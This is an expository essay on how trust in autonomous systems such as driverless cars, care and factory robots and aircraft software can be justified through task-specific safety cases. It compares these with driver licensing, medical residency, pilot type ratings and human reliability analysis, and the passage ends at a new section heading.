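# Justifying trust in autonomous systems through task-specific safety assurance

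## What it means to justify trust in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions without a person controlling it at the time. Examples include driverless cars, drones, crewless ships and factory robots that work beside people. Because these machines can injure people, somebody has to decide whether to let them operate, and on what evidence. The evidence for trusting a human being is often slight. A teenager may drive alone after a practical test lasting under an hour, whereas regulators and safety engineers usually expect a driverless car company to produce a written argument that its car is safe, supported by years of evidence.

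A driving examiner sees only a small part of what a teenager will meet on the road. A short test is acceptable because the examiner can assume that the candidate can see, can tell a child from a dustbin, and wants to avoid hitting either. Nobody can assume these things about a machine. What must its makers show before anyone has good reason to trust it to drive, and must that evidence differ in kind from what the examiner asks for?

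### What makes a system autonomous

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside human supervision and control. A remote-controlled robot does not qualify, but it becomes at least partly autonomous if it is given a built-in unit that chooses its moves. Since the boundary is blurred, Fisher and colleagues sort systems into levels, roughly following the scale that the engineering body SAE International drew up for road vehicles. The levels differ mostly in what the human operator must still do. Under partial autonomy, the operator watches throughout and must be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond when the system requests help. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave the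 system alone in some circumstances, such as within a certain area, and under full autonomy nobody ever needs to intervene. Safety is harder to ensure at the upper levels because engineers have so far relied on the watching human as a main safeguard, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*.

Autonomous systems are not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off its tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. A city street has neither of these protections. Newer autonomous systems work in surroundings that are complex, changing and only partly observable, and they pursue goals that nobody has fully specified, such as "Drive from York to London". A human driver works out the missing details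 along the way, but a driverless car needs another source for them.

Not everyone would call the railway autonomous. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, uses the word only for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, and calls simpler machines highly automated. The guide notes that this ability makes autonomous systems worth having but also makes it hard to be confident in them.

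McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For example, a robot that picks raspberries alongside farm workers senses the scene through cameras, which produce a grid of colours and distances. In the understanding step, software infers from the grid that there is a ripe berry at arm's length, a leaf half covering it and a human hand to the left. The readings and inferences together make up the robot's world model, on which the later steps depend. The software then decides what to do, perhaps to wait until the hand has gone. Finally, the arm moves and picks the berry. This changes the bush, so the cycle begins again with new images.

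"Understand" here is only a label for a stage of computation. For McDermid and colleagues, the most basic safety problem is that the machine lacks the contextual grasp people acquire as they grow up. The four steps are useful to engineers partly because they separate two kinds of failure. The world model may omit a hand that is there, or the model may be perfect and the software may still send the arm past the hand. Often one of the steps depends on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, so engineers cannot look up a written rule for how it tells a berry from a fingertip.

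### Trusting, relying and being trustworthy

Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people, and it is doubtful that anyone can trust a raspberry robot in their stricter sense of the word. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separated trusting people, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on their habits, fears or interests. Someone who trusts can be "betrayed, or at least let down", whereas Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would only have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that people may be disappointed when their alarm clock breaks, but it would be odd to say the clock had betrayed them.

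If Baier is right that trust means relying on someone's good will, people only rely on machines, and any good will belongs to those who build and run them. Some philosophers object that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. On other theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "risk-assessment views", trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that these theories erase the difference between trust and reliance. That objection is much weaker for machines, which have no good will for the theory to leave out, and engineers use "trust" in this thinner sense.

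Another of Baier's observations applies better to machines. Trust has three parts: one party trusts another *with* something, and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well. Baier remarks that normal people pick up the cues that mark the limits of what they are entrusted with. Designers can't count on a machine to do this, so they have to write down which task it may perform, where, and among which people. Much of the safety engineering for autonomous systems consists of specifying these limits.

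Trust also differs from trustworthiness, since trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Onora O'Neill, in the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures don't help a patient judge a particular doctor. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, and placing it well requires evidence of honesty, reliability and competence. By the same reasoning, a survey showing that passengers feel at ease in driverless cars would not be evidence that the cars are safe. The relevant evidence about the car itself concerns its competence and reliability, but the company that reports the test results must also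 be honest.

When engineers speak of justifying trust, they mean giving people good reason to believe that a system is trustworthy in some stated respect, not making them feel trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, as when a careful team assembles excellent evidence for a machine that later kills someone through a fault nobody foresaw. Engineers can justify trust and hope that it is also well-grounded, but they cannot offer certainty. As O'Neill said in her 2002 Reith Lectures, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust" (excerpted by the Trust & Technology Initiative, a Cambridge research network, 2018).

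### Assurance and the safety case

Engineers call this kind of justification assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's international vocabulary, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim must be a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated degree of uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The robot is safe" does not qualify. "Over five years in covered rows, among trained adult workers, the arm will injure someone less than once in a million hours of picking" comes much closer, though whoever makes the claim would still have to state how sure they are of the figure. Dstl stresses that assurance guarantees nothing. Its guide also advises the people who gather the evidence to try to make the system misbehave, and to question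 whether they looked hard enough if they find nothing unfavourable.

A *hazard* is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. For the raspberry robot, one hazard is the arm moving while a worker's hand is within its reach. Engineers address a hazard with a *safety requirement*, a testable statement of what the system or one of its parts must do to control that hazard. For example, the arm must stop within a fixed fraction of a second once a hand comes near.

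The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work safely. For road vehicles, it is usually called the operational design domain. The robot's domain might be covered rows in daylight with only trained adults present, which excludes a pick-your-own farm with small children. McDermid and colleagues warn that designers cannot assume a machine will always stay inside its domain, so they must also plan for what it does outside, particularly where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

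Some risk remains whatever the designers do, and this is called the *residual risk*. For example, the cameras may still, very rarely, fail to detect a glove the colour of raspberry leaves. Risk here combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences. The UK's Ministry of Defence undertakes to reduce identified risks to life to levels that are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", unless law or policy requires more. The amount of assurance a risk needs also depends on exposure. Dstl points out that a few machines used briefly may need less than thousands that run for years, and gives transatlantic airliners as a typical case where much assurance is needed.

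A *safety case* brings all this together. Habli and colleagues quote the much-cited definition in the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that is intended to show why a system is "acceptably safe" for a given use in a given environment. Because a safety case covers only a particular use and setting, a case for one job needs fresh argument before it can support another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot in a retirement home, which may be physically identical to one in a factory but involves different hazards and needs different precautions. The word "acceptably" implies that some risk will remain and that somebody must judge how much is too much.

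The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary sets a stricter requirement for an assurance case, of which a safety case is one kind, than Defence Standard 00-56 sets for a safety case. The vocabulary requires the argument to be sound, meaning that the reasoning is valid and every premise is true. Read literally, this means a document with one false premise was never an assurance case, even if many experts had approved it. Defence Standard 00-56 requires only that the argument be *intended* to justify its conclusion. The two requirements differ in the same way as well-grounded and justified trust, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a system can judge only whether trust is justified.

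### Where safety cases came from

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a nuclear site in north-west England. The British nuclear industry adopted them in response in 1965, as part of a change in how the state regulated dangerous plant. Regulation had previously centred on compliance with prescribed rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals, and the operator chooses how to meet them and must show that they are met. The reasoning was that those who design and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in an industry that changes quickly. Operators therefore have to explain why their plant is safe, not just show that they followed the rules.

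Other British industries took up the method, generally after a disaster of their own. Offshore oil and gas adopted it after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, and the railways after the 1987 King's Cross escalator fire and the 1988 Clapham rail crash. High-rise housing was the most recent to adopt it, after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, in which 72 people died.

People who work on autonomous systems had good reason to find safety cases attractive, because they had no adequate rulebook to comply with. When Fisher and colleagues reviewed the existing standards in 2020, most barely addressed autonomy or left it out. But the review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because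 they look sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows they work. O'Neill worries more generally that audits and targets leave staff "watching the boxes and not the patient".

Nearly everyone agrees that trusting a machine with dangerous work requires some justification, but they disagree about the form it should take. Many safety engineers want every system to have a safety case written for the one task and environment in which it will work. Others would license machines much as states license drivers and doctors, after tests and supervised practice, and let an authority revoke the license. A third group relies mainly on measurements of how often the machine causes harm compared with people doing the same work in comparable conditions.

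## How people come to be trusted with dangerous work

All three camps measure machines against people, openly or not, so it matters how people earn permission to do dangerous work. Formal checks on workers are old. Fisher and colleagues note that guild membership certified a craftsman's skill in European cities as early as the twelfth century. But most of what a modern examiner relies on is never tested.

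### What an examiner takes for granted

A seventeen-year-old taking a driving test has spent years on and beside roads as a pedestrian and passenger, and she sees roughly what the examiner sees. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, she will expect a child to follow it, even if her instructor never mentioned it. A bad crash would probably hurt her too, and she knows that a court could punish her for causing one. Her parents, teachers and neighbours have watched her for years. The examiner consults none of them, but if she had very poor coordination or were violent, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

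The examiner also knows how people learn. A learner who gives way to cyclists in Leeds will do so in York. In the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, the transport researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle make a case for testing driverless cars. They argue that practice in one set of conditions helps a human novice in others, whereas a car that lacks the hardware or software for snow gains nothing from driving in sunshine. Human failings are also familiar. Drivers get tired, drink, look at their phones and show off to friends, so legislators can write rules against all this in advance.

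Some of these presumptions will be false for some candidates, and officials check a few of them. British drivers must report conditions such as epilepsy, and every candidate must read a number plate from 20 metres. The eyesight check can be that quick only because the examiner also presumes that a person who can read the plate can recognise a pram or a policeman's raised hand.

Philosophers have argued at length about whether people may believe what strangers tell them, a question close to whether it is reasonable to presume so much about a stranger. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that nature had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching one to believe others. Even of great liars he wrote that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times", in a passage that Diller (2010) quotes in *Refining Reid’s Principle of Credulity*. The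 American philosopher Tyler Burge argued for a similar conclusion. As Graham (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational speaker, and a rational speaker is, other things being equal, a source of truth. A hearer may therefore accept the statement unless there are stronger reasons against it. Burge calls this right an entitlement, and the hearer has it without having to prove the speaker reliable. Critics object that this would permit gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a notebook that aliens drop, written in what looks like English, which seems to report that tigers have eaten their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the report, and the critics think that believing it would be irrational.

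The notebook case is useful because it excludes everything people know about one another. If the critics are right, default trust between people rests on evidence so plentiful that nobody needs to collect it deliberately. If Burge is right, the entitlement extends in principle to any rational source, and Graham remarks that on this argument it makes no difference whether the source is a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. Either view would let the examiner believe the candidate when she gives her name, but neither shows that she can drive, since an honest person may drive badly.

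### What a driving test measures

According to Sivak and Schoettle, most driver licensing tests examine vision, knowledge of the rules, and coordination of eye, hand and foot. In Britain, where people may drive cars from 17, candidates first pass a theory test that includes video clips of developing hazards. The practical test that follows has five parts and includes about 40 minutes of driving, according to the government's guide *What happens during the test*. In Ohio's road test, candidates steer around markers and then show an examiner that they can turn, stop, reverse, signal, choose a lane and keep their distance.

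Most novices can learn to handle a car in about six hours, according to one of the few studies covered in *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on learners by Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016). Learning to judge what other drivers are about to do takes longer, but nobody knows how much longer. Supervised practice can hide a learner's weakness in this skill until they drive alone, because the parent in the passenger seat chooses the route and what weather to practise in, and the parent's presence changes how the learner drives. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a 2026 trial of a programme to help parents teach their children to drive, cites research attributing over 45% of novice crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard.

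Road test results give some information about a new driver's crash risk. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. About 30% failed at the first attempt, but 95% eventually got a licence. In their first year, the new drivers, all of whom had passed the test, had 143 police-reported crashes per 1,000 drivers. Each failed attempt before passing was associated with an 11% higher crash rate over the first two months and an 8% higher rate over the first year, after the researchers adjusted for age, neighbourhood income and education, and other details of the licensing record.

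The differences by age are surprising:

| Age at licensing | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Eighteen-year-olds did worst, and Ohio's licensing rules are a likely reason. Applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of classes, 8 hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of supervised practice, and must hold a learner's permit for at least six months. From 18, applicants take the same test but don't have to meet any of these requirements. After adjustment, drivers licensed at 16 still had a crash rate 27% lower than those licensed at 18 over the first two months. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to training, because Walshe and colleagues counted crashes per driver, not per mile, and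 Ohio also restricts what its youngest drivers may do after they pass.

New drivers of any age are most dangerous when they first drive alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that crash rates fall fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles, then more slowly for years. HazAPP reports a 40% drop for teenagers after 18 months. Better skills explain only part of this improvement. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), new British drivers described changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about being a driver, as well as in ability. An examiner can learn little about a candidate's thrill-seeking from a 40-minute test.

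### Limits on the new driver

Many places have responded by issuing the licence in stages instead of making the test much harder. Under graduated licensing, a novice first drives under supervision and then alone but with restrictions, typically on driving at night and carrying young passengers. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall tested the effect across the United States in a 2011 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They used the quarterly rate of fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19 in every state from 1986 to 2007, and compared quarters when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with quarters when it restricted neither, adjusting for other influences.

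Among 16-year-olds, the stronger programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%). Among 18-year-olds, they were associated with a 12% higher rate (1% to 23%). For all four ages together the rate was 3% lower, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible explanation for the higher rate at 18 was that teenagers were waiting until then to avoid the restrictions, and so starting to drive with no experience. However, *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) reports that subsequent studies generally found neither a rise in crashes nor a notable rise in licensing at 18. Its own data on new drivers in California and North Carolina show that 16-year-olds crashed less after graduated licensing began, while the change for those who started at 17 or older was negligible.

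An Australian case gives clearer evidence about a single restriction. In 2007, New South Wales banned first-year drivers from carrying two or more passengers under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Such trips had produced 3% of these drivers' accidents but 18% of their fatalities. Moore and Morris (2021), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, used daytime crashes to estimate what would have happened at night without the ban, and found that the ban more than halved the crashes, casualties and deaths it targeted. Crashes also fell earlier in the evening, when the ban did not apply, and the benefit lasted beyond the first year. This suggests that the ban not only kept drivers at home but also helped them form safer habits.

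A restriction like this is much like an operating domain for a person. The state trusts a new driver in daylight, or alone at night, before it trusts her with a carload of friends at midnight. So even in driving, the usual example of trust based on little evidence, the test is only one of the safeguards. The state presumes that she can see and reason, tests whether she can control the car, and in many places limits the conditions she can drive in until she has had time to learn the rest.

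### How doctors earn wider responsibilities

Doctors face far more testing than drivers, over many more years. In the United States, most take a three-part national licensing exam. After medical school they enter a residency, usually lasting three to seven years, in which they treat patients under senior doctors who gradually give them more responsibility. A supervisor watches a resident take a history, then insert a line into a vein, then manage a ward overnight, and so gathers evidence that a written exam cannot provide.

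An American medical licence once meant much less than it does now. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), an essay arguing for common standards if states are to license medical AI, describes a late nineteenth-century market full of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey of North American medical schools, now known as the Flexner Report, which exposed how widely their teaching varied. Reformers had already begun to grade the schools, but the report spurred them to standardise training and set requirements for entering the profession. States still issue the licences, but Bressman notes that every state board now relies on fairly consistent requirements that national bodies oversee. These common requirements made examination results more informative, because an examiner can test a candidate on a small sample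 of diseases and infer competence in the others only if there is good reason to think that the candidate has studied them.

In most American states, the *scope of practice* of a medical licence, meaning the set of tasks it allows its holder to perform, is the whole of medicine, so the law does not stop a psychiatrist from removing an appendix. Hospitals prevent this by normally requiring surgeons to have "privileges" for a particular operation, which they grant after looking at the surgeon's training and the number of similar cases they have done. For a new technique, a hospital may also have an experienced colleague observe the first few operations. Patients seldom hear about this, which may be why medicine looks as if it runs on a single general licence.

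### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation regulators write task-specific checks into law. In the United States, a pilot needs a *type rating* as well as an ordinary licence to fly any jet, or any aircraft with a take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. The pilot earns the rating by training and passing a test on that type of aircraft. A rating for the Boeing 737 does not cover the Airbus A320, even for a captain with 20,000 hours. Pilots do much of the training in simulators, where instructors can simulate an engine failure at the worst moment of take-off without endangering anyone.

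Pilots must also keep showing that they are fit to fly after they qualify. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator once or twice a year to be re-examined. Captains must also pass a medical examination every year, and every six months from the age of 40. An American pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days may not carry passengers until they have caught up. These rules allow for the possibility that skill in one machine may not carry over to another or may not last, which is largely missing from the rules for driving licences.

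In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator's licence applies to a particular plant, and the operator must keep requalifying to hold it. Engineers also treat the operator as a component that can fail, and for a plant's safety case they estimate the chance of error in specific tasks, a practice called *human reliability analysis*. One method widely used in Britain is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the ergonomist Jeremy Williams devised in the 1980s.

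Suppose that a cooling pump trips and an operator must open a standby valve by following a written procedure. The analyst first matches the task to one of HEART's generic types. For moving a system into a new state by following procedures, with some checking, the basic error probability is 0.003, or three in a thousand. The analyst next lists the conditions that make error likelier here. Shortage of time can multiply the probability by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. These are worst cases, so the analyst judges what proportion of each effect applies, say 0.4 for the time pressure and 0.5 for the inexperience. Each condition then contributes a factor of (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1:

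- time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03

The operator will fail about once in 33 attempts. If the pump trips once in ten years on average, then about once in 330 years the valve will stay shut when it is needed. If that is too often, the engineers can look for the cheapest improvement. A design that removed the time pressure would cut the error probability to 0.006, whereas replacing the novice with a veteran would only halve it.

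Adding a second person reduces failures less than it would if the two worked independently, because people defer to one another and misread the same dial for the same reason. A colleague who independently missed one error in ten would reduce the failure probability from 0.03 to 0.003. An American method, THERP, adjusts for dependence between the two people. If the second person's performance depends heavily on the first's, the analyst raises the second person's chance of missing the error from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55. The probability that both fail is then about 0.017, a little over half the probability for one person alone.

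All these numbers are rough. The proportions are an analyst's judgement, and two competent analysts may disagree considerably about the same valve. Still, the exercise shows that societies sometimes ask for a case-by-case argument about people. When one mistake could release radiation over a county, engineers write down the task, the surroundings and the ways the person might fail, much as they would for a pump.

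### How far the difference is real

Task-specific checks on people increase with the stakes, but only loosely. They seem to depend more on the damage one mistake can do than on the total harm. Road crashes kill over a million people a year worldwide, while airliner crashes usually kill a few hundred. Yet a British driver who passes the test at 17 and avoids a ban never has to take another, and may drive any make of car anywhere in the country. Convenience also matters, since far more people need to drive to work than need to fly an airliner.

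Even the strictest of these checks rely on general human capacities. The examiner in the simulator tests whether a pilot can handle an engine failure in a 737, but assumes the pilot knows that a mountain is solid. The HEART analyst starts from 0.003 because that figure is supposed to hold for trained people in general. It rests on long experience of how people read instructions, hurry and forget. An engineer who replaced the operator with a newly designed machine could describe the same valve, procedure and shortage of time, but would have no such figure to start from.

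## The view that each system needs a safety case for its own task and environment

Without such a figure, engineers must work out what the new machine needs to be able to do, then find evidence that it can. John McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and their colleagues at the University of York, who develop methods for writing safety cases for autonomous systems, make the fullest argument for this approach. They think a machine needs a safety case for its particular job and setting because nobody has written down much of what makes a person safe at that job.

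### What people fill in for themselves

Someone who agrees to drive from York to London is told little more than the destination. She decides for herself to buy petrol before the tank is empty, go round a flooded lane, pull over for an ambulance, or turn back if the snow gets too deep. Nobody lists these decisions because any competent driver would make them. McDermid and colleagues point out that when a machine takes over the driving, it takes over these decisions too, with only what its designers specified or its training supplied. Even a behaviour that designers remember to specify can fail. One of the paper's examples of what designers should specify is that a driverless car gives way to emergency services, and it cites a 2023 crash in San Francisco as a sign that such cars don't always do so.

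Fisher and colleagues give examples from aviation. No rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice if one came off. Unless its designers had thought of this, software might register only that the aircraft had become unstable and keep choosing manoeuvres that need two wings. Pilots also know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and they can recognise an unfamiliar noise as a bad sign. In one real incident, an engine exploded and set off many apparently unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely.

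The written requirements for an aircraft rely on a trained pilot behaving professionally but don't spell out what that involves. Designers who replace the pilot with software therefore lack written requirements for much of the pilot's job. Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers must explicitly assess software for common sense and self-preservation, even where no examiner assesses people for them. Passengers can normally count on a pilot not to crash on purpose because she wants to live, but engineers need some other reason to expect the same of software.

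### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, the specification for an automated air traffic control system requires only that aircraft never come too close to one another. The system could satisfy this by grounding every flight. Everyone involved wants the planes to fly, but the specification has to require that too, perhaps by setting a maximum time that a flight may wait for clearance.

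In that example one more sentence would fix the specification. Burton and colleagues think that a complete specification is very difficult, if not impossible, for most autonomous systems, and they give three reasons:

- **The environment is open.** A city street contains too many kinds of people and vehicles to list. Any list would also go out of date, as new forms of transport arrive and people change how they behave around driverless cars.
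- **The system is complex.** A learned component that looks for pedestrians produces probabilities, and these can jump about. It might give an object an 83% chance of being a person in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it might give a 26% chance of a person and a 67% chance of a road sign.
- **People hand over decisions.** If a driver is ready to take control, the designers of a driver-assistance system can leave the hardest situations to her. A car with no driver needs some response to every situation, including those in which no response is completely safe.

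The details missing from a specification are often subtle. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) compares two roads on which a car's sensors detect much the same stretch of free space. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can reasonably use the free lane. The other runs past a school just after lessons have ended. A school bus is waiting on the left, and children may step out between the parked cars on the right, so even the legal speed may be too fast, though it might be fine on a public holiday. A specification that said "drive where the road is clear" would treat the two roads alike.

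Machine learning lets engineers train a system on examples without first defining what they want. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts this as an advantage of learned components, which suit problems that nobody can specify in detail. But engineers still have to show that the learned behaviour is what they intended, and they have no full statement of that intention to check it against. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect.

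Burton and colleagues find the same gap in medicine. Their example is AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors want to cure the patient, but the designers had to give the program a much narrower task. It uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to place the patient in one of 750 states. It then recommends one of five dose levels for intravenous fluids and one of five for drugs that raise blood pressure, choosing those most likely to move the patient towards a better state. The program does not use the patient's history and cannot examine the patient, so it may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

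It is hard to find out how much this matters. Overall, the program recommended more of the drugs and less fluid than patients had received. The best test would be to follow its advice and see how patients fared, but the advice might harm them. The developers instead used past records to estimate how its choices would have turned out. They had to assume that the doctors' decisions, too, had depended only on the patient's recorded state at that moment, although doctors consider much that this leaves out.

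### Simplifying the surroundings

Engineers can also narrow the semantic gap by simplifying the system's environment. Barriers and signals on the Docklands Light Railway left its designers a fairly short list of events to plan for, so the trains did not need to recognise a school or predict whether a cyclist was about to swerve. Much of the railway's good safety record is therefore evidence about the railway as a whole, including its barriers. It provides very little evidence about whether the same control software could run a tram down a shopping street.

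Simplifying assumptions about the environment can fail even on a railway. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One group discussed a robot that patrols beside railway lines looking for landslips and overgrown vegetation. They noted that it would have to cope with trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage better. Participants wanted safety cases to state their assumptions about the robot and its environment explicitly. Assuming that nobody will be on the track is reasonable behind a good fence, but the assumption has to be written down before anyone can question whether the fence is intact.

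Car makers can choose where their cars drive, though they can't fence off a city. Burton and colleagues describe systems that drive only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and others that keep to parts of a city for which the makers have very detailed maps. Each restriction reduces the number of situations the designers have to specify, but it also makes the car less useful. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, restricting them will also leave roads less safe than they could be.

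### One robot in two buildings

Even if engineers knew everything about how a machine would behave, they couldn't say whether it was safe without knowing where it would work and who would be near it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the precautions a humanoid robot would need in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use on contact and take particular care over its control software. In the factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

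Neither set of precautions would work in the other building. A grip gentle enough for a ninety-year-old's wrist might be too weak for the factory's parts, and a switch for technicians won't protect a resident who grabs the robot's arm at night. The York engineers therefore treat safety as a property of a machine in a particular use. *Assured Autonomy*, a 2020 report on a series of workshops, likewise describes assurance as "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all".

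ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, allows engineers to analyse a part separately from any particular vehicle. Assessing a part once for use anywhere would save a great deal of work, but McDermid, Jia and Habli have found this kind of analysis difficult even for an electric motor. One manufacturer may fit a motor to each wheel, another may put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, and a third may drive only the rear wheels. An analyst who doesn't know which car the motor is for has to consider all these arrangements, which is harder than analysing one actual design. The problem is likely to be greater for a humanoid robot, which has far more possible uses than a motor.

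### The argument in full

The case for this view can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Doing dangerous work safely takes perception, background knowledge and judgement that nobody has fully written down.
2. Nearly all the adults who apply to do such work have these capacities, and other people usually notice when someone lacks them.
3. Nobody can presume that a machine has them, because it has only what its designers specified or its training supplied.
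4. The capacities that matter, and the harm that follows if one is missing, depend on the task and the surroundings.
5. Nobody should put a machine to dangerous work without good reason to believe that it is acceptably safe.

Before an autonomous system starts work, its makers should state what it must be able to do in its specific task and environment, and give evidence that it can.

Premise 3 depends most on current technology. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at combining the relevant details of a scene, such as the school, the bus and the date. Their article reviews other research and does not measure drivers against machines, and they expect AI to narrow the gap. They also note that general-purpose models, which developers train on very broad data, now handle language and images well. A car with such a model might slow down outside a school at the right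 time of day without anyone writing a rule about schools. In April 2025, the York engineers' Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced funding to study how developers could safely use the most advanced AI in fully autonomous driving.

However, a machine might acquire common sense well before anyone had grounds to assume it had. People could gradually gather the kind of evidence they have about one another by using a general-purpose model in many kinds of work, provided that its developers did not keep replacing it with a different one. The developers would still need safety cases, but these could be shorter because they could take some capacities for granted and argue only about what was specific to the job.

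General competence would weaken premise 4 too, but less. A robot that could recognise frailty might soften its grip in the care home without an engineer setting the limit in advance, but the robot would still be heavy and could fall on someone. McDermid, Jia and Habli ask whether their approach can still work for general-purpose AI, which may have no fixed task to analyse. They conclude that it remains relevant but must adapt, and admit that adapting it quickly enough is proving hard.

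### Whether the demand is fair

One objection is that requiring a safety case holds machines to a standard of proof that nobody has applied to people. A learner driver does not have to submit an argument that she will cope with every road she might drive on. No complete specification of good human driving exists, and examiners cannot inspect her reasoning. Burton and colleagues similarly acknowledge that doctors' explanations of their own decisions may be rationalisations after the fact.

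Fisher and colleagues give the engineers' reply, which is that examiners leave some human characteristics untested because nearly everyone has them and their absence is usually obvious. On this view, the examiner already has evidence that the learner driver has these characteristics, so not testing for them isn't lenient. Autonomous systems sometimes need fewer tests than people do. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude needn't be shown to land, although every human pilot must show that they can. Fisher and colleagues would also excuse software from checks for aggression, impulsiveness or a big ego.

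That last exemption looks too broad. Ullrich and colleagues report that driving software behaves more aggressively when it predicts other road users' movements by assuming they will respond to its plans. Engineers therefore need to test whether the software pushes into gaps, even though it has no temper to assess.

The reply explains why a machine's makers must supply a different kind of evidence, but not how much they should supply. The objection is stronger on this point. Ohio lets new drivers onto the road despite their high crash rate in the first year. If a regulator kept a driverless car off the road until its makers had shown that it would do far better than those drivers, the car's lack of common sense would not explain the difference in treatment.

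The York engineers have not settled where the threshold should be. McDermid and colleagues concede that their method is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. In 2019, Burton and colleagues found no consensus on how to structure a compelling case for highly automated driving. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps that engineers must close before they can assure such systems as well as conventional ones. A company may therefore have to prove that its car is safe enough without an agreed standard of proof.

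## How a safety case is built for one task and one environment

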